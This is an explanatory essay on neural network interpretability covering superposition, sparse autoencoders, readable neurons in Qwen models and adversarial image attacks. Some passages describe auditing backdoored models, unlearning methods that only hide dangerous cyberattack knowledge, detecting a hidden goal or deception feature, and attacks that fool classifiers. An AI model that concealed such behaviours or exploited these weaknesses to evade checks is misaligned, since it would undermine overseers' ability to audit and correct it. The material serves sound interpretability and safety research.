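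In their example, a text has one of four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next word, and the network has a single on-or-off neuron. If the neuron responds to one feature, the network gets that case right and otherwise has to guess among three words, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it responds to two features, the network always has to guess between two words, but the average loss is only about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mentions two further causes, noise in the neurons and penalties that discourage activity. Superposition is still a common explanation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, presents it as one way that polysemantic neurons can arise.

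If superposition is common, networks are hard to interpret partly because of how they represent features, as well as because of their size. Each feature is spread over many neurons (a distributed representation), and each neuron takes part in many features. Someone could then study every neuron in a fairly small network and still not find its features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. Researchers run the original network on a large number of inputs and record the activations in one layer. They then train the autoencoder to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, which it learns at the same time. The version that Bricken and colleagues used works like this:

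Encoder: f = ReLU(W₁(x − c) + b)
Decoder: x̂ = W₂f + c
Loss: (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

x is the list of activations, and f lists how strongly each feature is present. The decoder's weights, W₂, contain a direction for each feature, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. The biases b and c are also learned. The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using too many features too strongly. Researchers choose λ to balance the two.

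The triangle shows why the second part is necessary. The activations (1, 0) could mean that A is present at strength 1. But the three directions add up to zero, so A at strength 3 with B and C at strength 2 each also gives (1, 0). Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 7 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, simpler description.

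The autoencoder does not label its features, so people or language models look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to describe what those inputs have in common.

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried this on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations and focused on one that had learned 4,096 features. One feature responded to text in Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the text that activated the feature and 98% of the text that activated it strongly. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. The feature's direction had appreciable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron that matched it best responded to a mixture of other languages.

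The researchers also tested whether the model used its features. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When they forced a feature to stay highly active, the model wrote text that fitted the feature's description. One of the researchers then rated how easy a sample of features and neurons were to interpret, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater could not even guess what the neuron represented.

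A list of 4,096 features is eight times as long as a list of 512 neurons, but people found it much easier to understand. This complicates Søgaard's view that the remedy for opacity is a shorter description. Researchers soon trained autoencoders on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and later linked features like these into attribution graphs, which diagram how a model reaches an answer.

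### Incomplete and unstable lists

The 4,096 features did not capture everything the layer did. The layer normally improves the model's predictions, and when Bricken and colleagues replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of that improvement. With an autoencoder of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. The researchers expected the remainder to consist of a very large number of rare features, so each further gain would require many more features.

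Longer lists also divide the features more finely. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. One long list contained over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suspected that there is an ideal set of features that a long enough list would reveal.

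Later results made this look less likely. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the other autoencoder had a matching feature whose directions were within about 46 degrees of its own, which is close in a space with so many dimensions. In Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. In a much smaller model, with about 33,000 features per autoencoder, they shared 42%.

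Some features that appeared in only one list were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single list can miss features that people would understand. Paulo and Belrose concluded that such a list is one useful way to divide up a network's activations, but probably not the full set of features that the network "truly" uses.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot check an autoencoder's list of features against them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) by creating artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak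 evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

But the features that differ between lists may not matter much. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. On average, a feature from one list reappeared in about 75% of the others. Most features were either stable, appearing in nearly every list, or unstable, appearing in almost none. Removing stable features worsened the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words.

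The results on GPT-2 are more encouraging than those on Llama, but part of the difference may come from scale. GPT-2 is a much smaller model, and these lists had only 16,384 features. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller models and shorter lists. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features pointed in different directions each time but, as a group, covered much the same region of the space of activations, so the autoencoders seemed to be dividing up the same thing in different ways.

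### Curved features

This could happen if some features are not single directions. The addition network, for example, placed its numbers on circles. A circle lies in a plane, and many sets of directions describe that plane equally well. Two autoencoders could therefore represent the same circle with different features.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found circles and other curved shapes in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface. Nearby points have similar meanings. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from one point to another, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's answers changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

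An autoencoder tends to represent a shape like this with many overlapping features that each cover a different part. This falls between two simpler methods it could use. One uses a few features as axes, so that every point on the shape is a mixture of the same features, and the other uses a separate feature for each small part. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026), a summary of the same research, gives temperature as an example. One feature responds to cold weather and its effects, and another to extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but neither feature alone shows that the model has a continuous scale of temperature.

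Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains why autoencoders with different starting weights produce different lists. It would also explain why changing a single feature often has erratic effects on a model, since the change can push the activations off the curve. They suggest looking for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, and have used this method to find new shapes in Llama.

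The idea is promising, but it is unclear how many of a network's features are curved. Bhalla and colleagues did the work at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools and so has an interest in the success of such methods. In July 2026, TechTalks' *Why Goodfire’s block-sparse featurizers are a breakthrough in AI interpretability* reported on the company's replacement for the sparse autoencoder. The new method looks for blocks of directions instead of single ones. Other researchers also study curved representations. For example, *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (2026) develops a theory of features defined over curved spaces.

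### Finding one concept without listing them all

An imperfect list of features could still be good enough for practical purposes. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this in which they tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including disguised ones. They trained their detectors on some kinds of disguise and tested them on others.

The simplest detector was a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations. Researchers fit the weights to examples that people had labelled harmful or harmless. The probe was almost perfect, even on new disguises. Detectors that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not sort even the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 features could, but were clearly worse on new disguises. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained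 on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

Smith and colleagues were not sure why this happened. The model might have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the probe was combining many other features, or it might have one that the autoencoder missed. Because of these and similar results elsewhere, the team made research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also found that sparse autoencoders occasionally beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to those methods did not consistently improve results.

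Supporters reply that it is too early to give up on sparse autoencoders. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) argues that they have already shown that models contain many concepts people can understand. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, written by the researchers who found the negative results, accepts that a future version might be useful. Smith and colleagues still recommend autoencoders for exploring problems that nobody understands yet. In their own project, they used an autoencoder to discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected this before comparing the detectors.

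This difference between the two methods matters for the evidence argument, which holds that nobody can know whether a system has goals of its own without understanding how it works inside. A probe can detect harmful requests in a network that nobody fully understands, so people can answer some questions about what a network represents without a complete explanation of it. But a probe needs labelled examples, and while people can easily write harmful and harmless requests, they do not agree on which AI systems have goals of their own.

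A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels, so it might reveal a goal that nobody thought to look for. However, the list of features it produces is incomplete and can change with the random starting weights. If researchers find no feature for deceiving people, the autoencoder may have missed it. Any such feature they do find may be active only because the model is processing a story about a liar.

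## Reading single neurons in the Qwen language models

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too tangled to read. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, argued that this was a mistake. In his view, the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition, and people can now understand most neurons in modern language models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

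Several prominent people in the industry praised the essay, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, attributes the excitement to the hope that understanding how models think could let people work out why AI agents "go rogue" and stop them. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and some researchers think it changes little.

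### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata now thinks that neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes. A Chinese news report on the essay, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, lists things that activate it, including a fox's pointed face, flames, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, suppress it. Cammarata attributes the fur and whiskers in the generated images to the method that produced them. The network's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so the method tended to add such details whether or not they helped activate the neuron.

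He also now thinks the "dog" neurons that carry the car signal respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, and that later neurons use this to recognise both dogs and cars. If the network had spread the car signal over dog neurons to save space, some later neuron should recover it from that particular combination, but he found none that did. *Zoom In* presented no other circuit of this kind, and he knows of no others.

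New experiments support the reinterpretation. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 using improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the improved version. Both networks were the same size and trained on the same photographs, so a shortage of neurons can't fully explain why the original neurons were hard to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different types.

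In a more extreme test, he cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were still interpretable, and one replaced ten separate curve detectors. But this may not be the hardest test for the superposition hypothesis, because curves appear in almost every photograph, whereas the features that shared space in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues were rare.

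### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Some neurons still respond to things that seem unrelated, and Cammarata thinks most of them started by responding to one thing and gradually added others. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy" as well, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. In an example from 雷峰网, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, then round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli, so anyone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination was random.

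If neurons take on new functions by generalizing from their main one, the main function is a good clue to the rest, and researchers can study the network directly instead of training an autoencoder first. Under superposition, knowing one of a neuron's functions is almost no help in predicting the others.

Recursive generalization could be used to explain anything, because it is easy to make up a chain of associations between almost any two things afterwards. Testing it properly requires following the neuron through training and confirming that it detected "diy" before "do it yourself". Cammarata has done this for some neurons and reports that the idea was right in every case he checked, but a count over randomly chosen neurons would be stronger evidence.

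### What counts as one job

Cammarata's main figures for language models concern "poles" rather than whole neurons. A neuron in a Qwen model works differently from a ReLU neuron, because its activation can be strongly negative as well as positive. It computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so g acts as a gate. If g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and about −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3, the activation is about −0.3 when u is 2 and about 0.3 when u is −2.

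The neuron then multiplies its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, by the activation and adds the result to the current token's list. A positive activation adds the output vector and a negative one subtracts it, so each neuron has two poles, one for each sign.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. The figures from 2023 were far lower. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure in a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI.

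Models and tools have improved since then, but the result also depends on how researchers count. A neuron with one job at each pole counts as two clean poles, even if the jobs are unrelated. The result also depends on how weak a response researchers include. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be one job or several. Some of its other responses seemed unrelated until Cammarata noticed that the next word was "boat". The tool did not detect this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

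He advises against treating 90% as a precise score. In a model with a million neurons, a remainder of only 2 to 4% of the poles would still be 40,000 to 80,000.

### Removing, predicting and imitating neurons

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic tests on a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In this "mixture of experts" model, the neurons are divided into blocks called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. Another block, the shared expert, is used for every token.

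For every token, the researchers kept the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, it would have risen to 2.058, and the typical probability that the model gave to the right next token would have fallen by about 6%. So most of the chosen experts' neurons hardly matter for each token. But a different set matters for each token, so the result doesn't show that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons. The loss is also an average, so a small rise can hide serious damage to a rare skill.

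Tigges and colleagues then examined what the strong activations do by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron and how later ones use its output. They grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to the job the neuron was doing. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This standard differs from asking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, since texts on different subjects can belong to one mode if the network uses the neuron the same way for both. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

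AI agents also ran experiments on neurons and described the neurons in plain language. A separate language model used these descriptions in several tests.

- It predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text. This shows that the descriptions contain real information, but random text is an easy comparison. A description as vague as "American places" would usually be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. Passages about Utah would be a harder test.
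- It estimated the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers disabled the neuron and put these estimates in its place, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. This is a better test because the estimates have to be accurate enough for the rest of the network to use. But it covers only strong activations, and more than a quarter of the restorable damage remained.
- It wrote new text to activate the neuron, and this text produced higher activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The description must therefore have identified something that drives the neuron. It could still have missed another trigger, and the images that misled researchers about 4e:55 also activated that neuron strongly.

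Other studies disagree about whether neurons are the right units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as the features of a sparse autoencoder. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that for AlexNet, an image network from 2012, the directions along which activations vary most gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata's results on InceptionV1 suggest that the age of the network's design might matter.

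### One output for many inputs

Researchers usually label a neuron by what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic also looked at what it adds to the model's output. One example is a neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two have little in common except the name "John", and the neuron makes that word more likely in both cases. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

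In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is consistent with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, as the John neuron does. But it suggests that researchers were often looking at what a neuron responds to when they should have been looking at what it contributes.

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether single neurons store facts, and found that they usually don't. Making a model get a fact wrong generally required changing many neurons. But most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still see what they contributed. Information spread over many neurons is therefore laborious to read, but not necessarily impossible.

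### Up to 286,000 neurons per token

If most neurons are readable, the next question is how many a person would have to read. Tigges and colleagues measured this in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

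Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many. The pattern was the same but weaker in the other three families of dense models, which are ordinary models without separate experts.

| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
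|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Clear labels do not remove the opacity that comes from a model's size. A person reading one label per second would need more than three days to get through the 286,000 labels for a single token.

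The group also questioned the 7.8% figure for Goodfire's own model, because Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons in the count, the share of active neurons kept was about 18%, although 12% would be enough to stay within the same limit if the selection covered all the neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router sending similar tokens to each expert. inneratom-ai has not checked this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

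These counts probably overstate how many neurons someone must read to answer a particular question. They measure how many a model needs to predict all kinds of text almost as well as before, and explaining why it wrote one word may take far fewer. A larger model also starts with a lower loss, so a rise of 2.9% is a tighter limit for it. Even so, the number of neurons to read grows with the model, and nothing in Goodfire's results suggests otherwise.

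### Labelling the parts and explaining the whole

Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), a summary of the magazine's article on the dispute. He also thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. There is no agreed unit for measuring understanding, so 0.01% is no more precise than 90%. The two figures need not conflict, because a person can label nearly every part of a network and still be unable to explain what the network does.

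For example, Network A detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Its two hidden neurons have perfect labels: h1 is "how many inputs are on" and h2 is "both inputs are on". The output is h1 − 2·h2. If the last weight is changed from −2 to −1, both labels are still correct, but the output is now 1 whenever at least one input is on. The labels are the same for both networks because the networks differ only in how they combine the neurons. Labels for a language model's neurons likewise don't describe its billions of weights or the attention operations that move information between tokens.

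The researchers who decoded the addition network replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with formulas at once, and the loss hardly changed. This was a much harder test than any of Goodfire's. The 73% recovery in Qwen concerns the damage from disabling one neuron. If researchers replaced every neuron in Qwen with an estimate based on its description, errors in the early layers would affect all the later ones, and the model might not work at all.

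Explanations also need to hold in unfamiliar situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) argues that a good explanation should tell people more about what a model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt. The blogger suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A description based on ordinary text might fail in these cases, where people most want a warning.

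Two other critics doubt that the essay changes much. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim*, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. The tests by Tigges and colleagues, which came out three weeks later, partly address his first complaint but not his second. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on the addition network, finds the research interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. His team had already announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), that it was moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards methods that solve specific safety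 problems.

Cammarata accepts some of this. He says that some people have taken his claims too far, that the good news has limits, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Judging by Network A, they could matter a great deal.

### Using neurons to detect, steer and audit

Neuron labels could still be useful without a complete explanation of the model. In their other post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this on safety problems. They had an AI agent or a simple search program choose neurons whose inputs and outputs seemed relevant, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, people can use the neurons when they have no labelled examples.

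Researchers can also use neurons to steer a model. An active neuron adds its output vector to the current token's list of numbers. Researchers can add the same vector themselves, even when the neuron is inactive, to push the model towards what the neuron normally contributes. With the right sign, for example, adding the John neuron's vector should make the model more likely to write "John". Shone and Dunlap found that this method worked about as well as steering methods that require training. People can therefore influence a model's behaviour without being able to explain it fully. This matters for the control argument, which depends on whether people can correct a system.

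The audits are more directly relevant to the evidence argument. Shone and Dunlap studied models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, which appear only in response to a particular trigger. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the model before this extra training, and the differences helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

They also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. These models did worse on questions about the subject, as they would if the knowledge were gone. But most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, and examining the neurons helped to show how.

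The unlearning result supports one premise of the evidence argument, since a model that has lost some knowledge and a model that withholds it can give the same answers. But it also shows that people can sometimes tell the two apart without understanding the whole network. In these cases, Shone and Dunlap could compare each model with an earlier version that lacked the hidden behaviour. If a model acquired a goal of its own during its original training, there might be no such version to compare it with.

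## Images altered too slightly to see: categories that differ from ours

A network can give very different answers to two photographs that look the same to a person. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made tiny changes to photographs that the image network AlexNet had classified correctly. In every example they published, AlexNet classified the altered photograph as an ostrich. The typical change to a pixel was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. Another network, trained to recognise cars, stopped recognising them after similar changes. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples.

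Szegedy and colleagues found the changes with the same kind of calculus used to train a network. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the pixels, looking for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong label. The method worked on every image they tried.

Random changes do far less harm than changes chosen to cause errors. The researchers added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. Chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy to zero.

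Images altered to mislead one network can also mislead another. The researchers trained two networks on separate halves of the digits and altered images to mislead one of them. When they enlarged the changes somewhat, the other network misclassified 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% of images altered with random noise of the same size.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose a program multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a car if the total score is above zero. Someone who knows the weights can raise every pixel that has a negative weight and lower every pixel that has a positive one, so that every change pushes the score down. The total shift is

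shift = (change per pixel) × (average size of the weights) × (number of pixels)

If 10,000 pixels each have a weight of size 0.01, and each pixel's value changes by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1. A car photograph that scored 0.5 would then score −0.5. If the direction of each change were random, most of the effects would cancel out.

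| Number of pixels | Shift when every change is harmful | Typical shift when the directions are random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a deep network, though not a single weighted sum, behaves enough like one for small changes to add up in the same way. A ReLU, for example, passes positive numbers on unchanged. They tested this on GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron. Changing each pixel by the smallest step an image file can record was enough to change how the network classified a photograph.

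The explanation also predicts that models with no hidden layers should be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% on altered images. (These changes were large enough to see, but people could still read the digits easily.)

### Useful patterns that people do not see

The linear account explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not why the weights respond to such faint patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the weights do so partly because these patterns help to classify photographs.

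"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a number, f(x), computed from an image x. In the simplest case there are two categories, and the label y is +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning it tends to point to the right category. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes every image, within a set limit, to make y × f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

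To find out how much non-robust features can contribute, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They might slightly alter a photograph of a dog so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". It still obviously looked like a dog to a person. They then trained a new network only on images altered and relabeled this way, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

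| Training images | Accuracy on normal photographs |
|---|---|
| Normal photographs, correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered photographs, new label chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered photographs, new label set by a fixed rule | 43.7% |
| None (guessing) | 10% |

The fixed rule might relabel every dog as a cat and every cat as a ship. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then classify real dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong. The new network's accuracy of 43.7% means it had learned something else from the altered images that also holds for normal photographs. Some of a network's strange errors therefore reflect real patterns that people do not use.

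Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that this explains every adversarial example. They cite a researcher who constructed some that contain no useful patterns. Others also dispute the interpretation of their main result, as the title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) indicates. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether such features are real aspects of the world or artefacts. It also describes experiments where people agreed with the machine's labels for some adversarial images more often than chance, so the patterns may not be completely invisible to people.

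Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that interference between features that share neurons is another cause. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, a bias of −0.31 would cancel the weak reading that one active feature gives its neighbour. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are active, their readings add up to 0.62. The bias cancels only half of that, so the network wrongly detects the absent feature. Such combinations are rare in ordinary data, but an attacker can create them.

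In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and that training against attacks reduced superposition. They could not measure superposition directly in a real image network, but sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, as expected if those versions had less superposition. If Cammarata is right that real networks contain little superposition, it can't be the main cause of their vulnerability to attacks. The explanations are compatible, and researchers have not agreed on how much each contributes.

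The result of Ilyas and colleagues also suggests that networks are hard to interpret for a reason besides size and superposition. They argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both accurate and meaningful to people. Even a short, complete description of such a feature might mean nothing to a reader.

### How robust networks are now

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered images with the correct labels to the training data. In an early test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce a network's error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

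Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 classified 93.6% of normal photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The robust model's accuracy fell to 75.3% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range. On ImageNet, a harder collection with a thousand categories, the robust models averaged 73.1% on normal photographs and 46.7% under attacks half as large. *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes even this narrow problem as largely unsolved.

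Models that handle both images and text have the same weakness. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. Its average accuracy fell from about 55% to zero under their strongest attack. Adversarial training did not help the ordinary model, but when they first replaced its image-processing part with a robust version, accuracy under attack rose to 30%, and accuracy on normal images was 49%. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) gives a more serious example, in which an attack makes a model mistake a military tank for an ambulance.

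Making a network resistant to small changes in images also does not make it categorize them as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers strongly disagreed. For example, one might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers in the study matched people's choices about half the time.

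The average was bound to be 50% because exactly one of the two classifiers had to match each person's choice. A better comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to create the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that best resisted attacks agreed with people no more often than the rest did. Because these pictures are unusual, the difference is probably much smaller on ordinary photographs.

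### Wheeler's argument from misclassification

Wheeler uses adversarial examples to argue for caution about giving AI systems operational autonomy. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People should hand over control only to a system that reliably sorts the world into the categories that matter to them, such as combatants and non-combatants.
2. Deep networks sometimes sort the world differently, in ways that are opaque to people.
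3. People should therefore hesitate to hand over control to deep networks.

Wheeler states the requirement more strongly, saying that a system needs reliable categories to have even operational autonomy. But by Wheeler's own definition, a system has operational autonomy once people give it control, whether or not it is reliable. The requirement makes more sense as a condition a system should meet before people give it control.

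How strict the requirement should be depends on the task. A program that sorts holiday photographs can make many mistakes without doing much harm, but a weapon cannot. People also misclassify things, so a fair standard would compare a system with the people it would replace. The requirement concerns the system's answers rather than its methods. The addition network got its sums right, although it used sines and cosines, which few people would use to add two numbers.

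There is good evidence that networks sometimes categorize things differently from people, but it is less clear how often this happens when nobody is trying to cause it. Szegedy and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples are extremely unlikely to occur by chance, which would explain why networks do so well on ordinary tests. They are therefore a greater concern for weapons, which an enemy may try to fool, than for most cars. Even so, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes could make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle.

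Networks can also learn the wrong category without any attacker. Wheeler repeats a story, possibly untrue, about a network that learned to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather, because most of the photographs of enemy tanks had cloudy skies.

Wheeler also expects adversarial training to move a model's weaknesses elsewhere, like flattening a lump under a carpet. This is partly right. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. But adversarial training does reduce the weakness, since 75% accuracy under one kind of attack is a real improvement on zero.

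### Does the argument depend on opacity?

Unreliability is enough reason to hesitate to use a model, even if the model isn't opaque. The model that distinguished 3s from 7s had one weight per pixel and no hidden layers, so anyone could follow its calculation. It would still be a mistake to rely on it where someone might alter the images.

Opacity matters because it makes unreliability harder to measure. In the example with 10,000 pixels, the sizes of the weights add up to 100, so changing every pixel by at most s can shift the score by at most 100 × s. We can therefore calculate, without testing, that a photograph with a score of 0.5 is safe from any change smaller than 0.005 per pixel.

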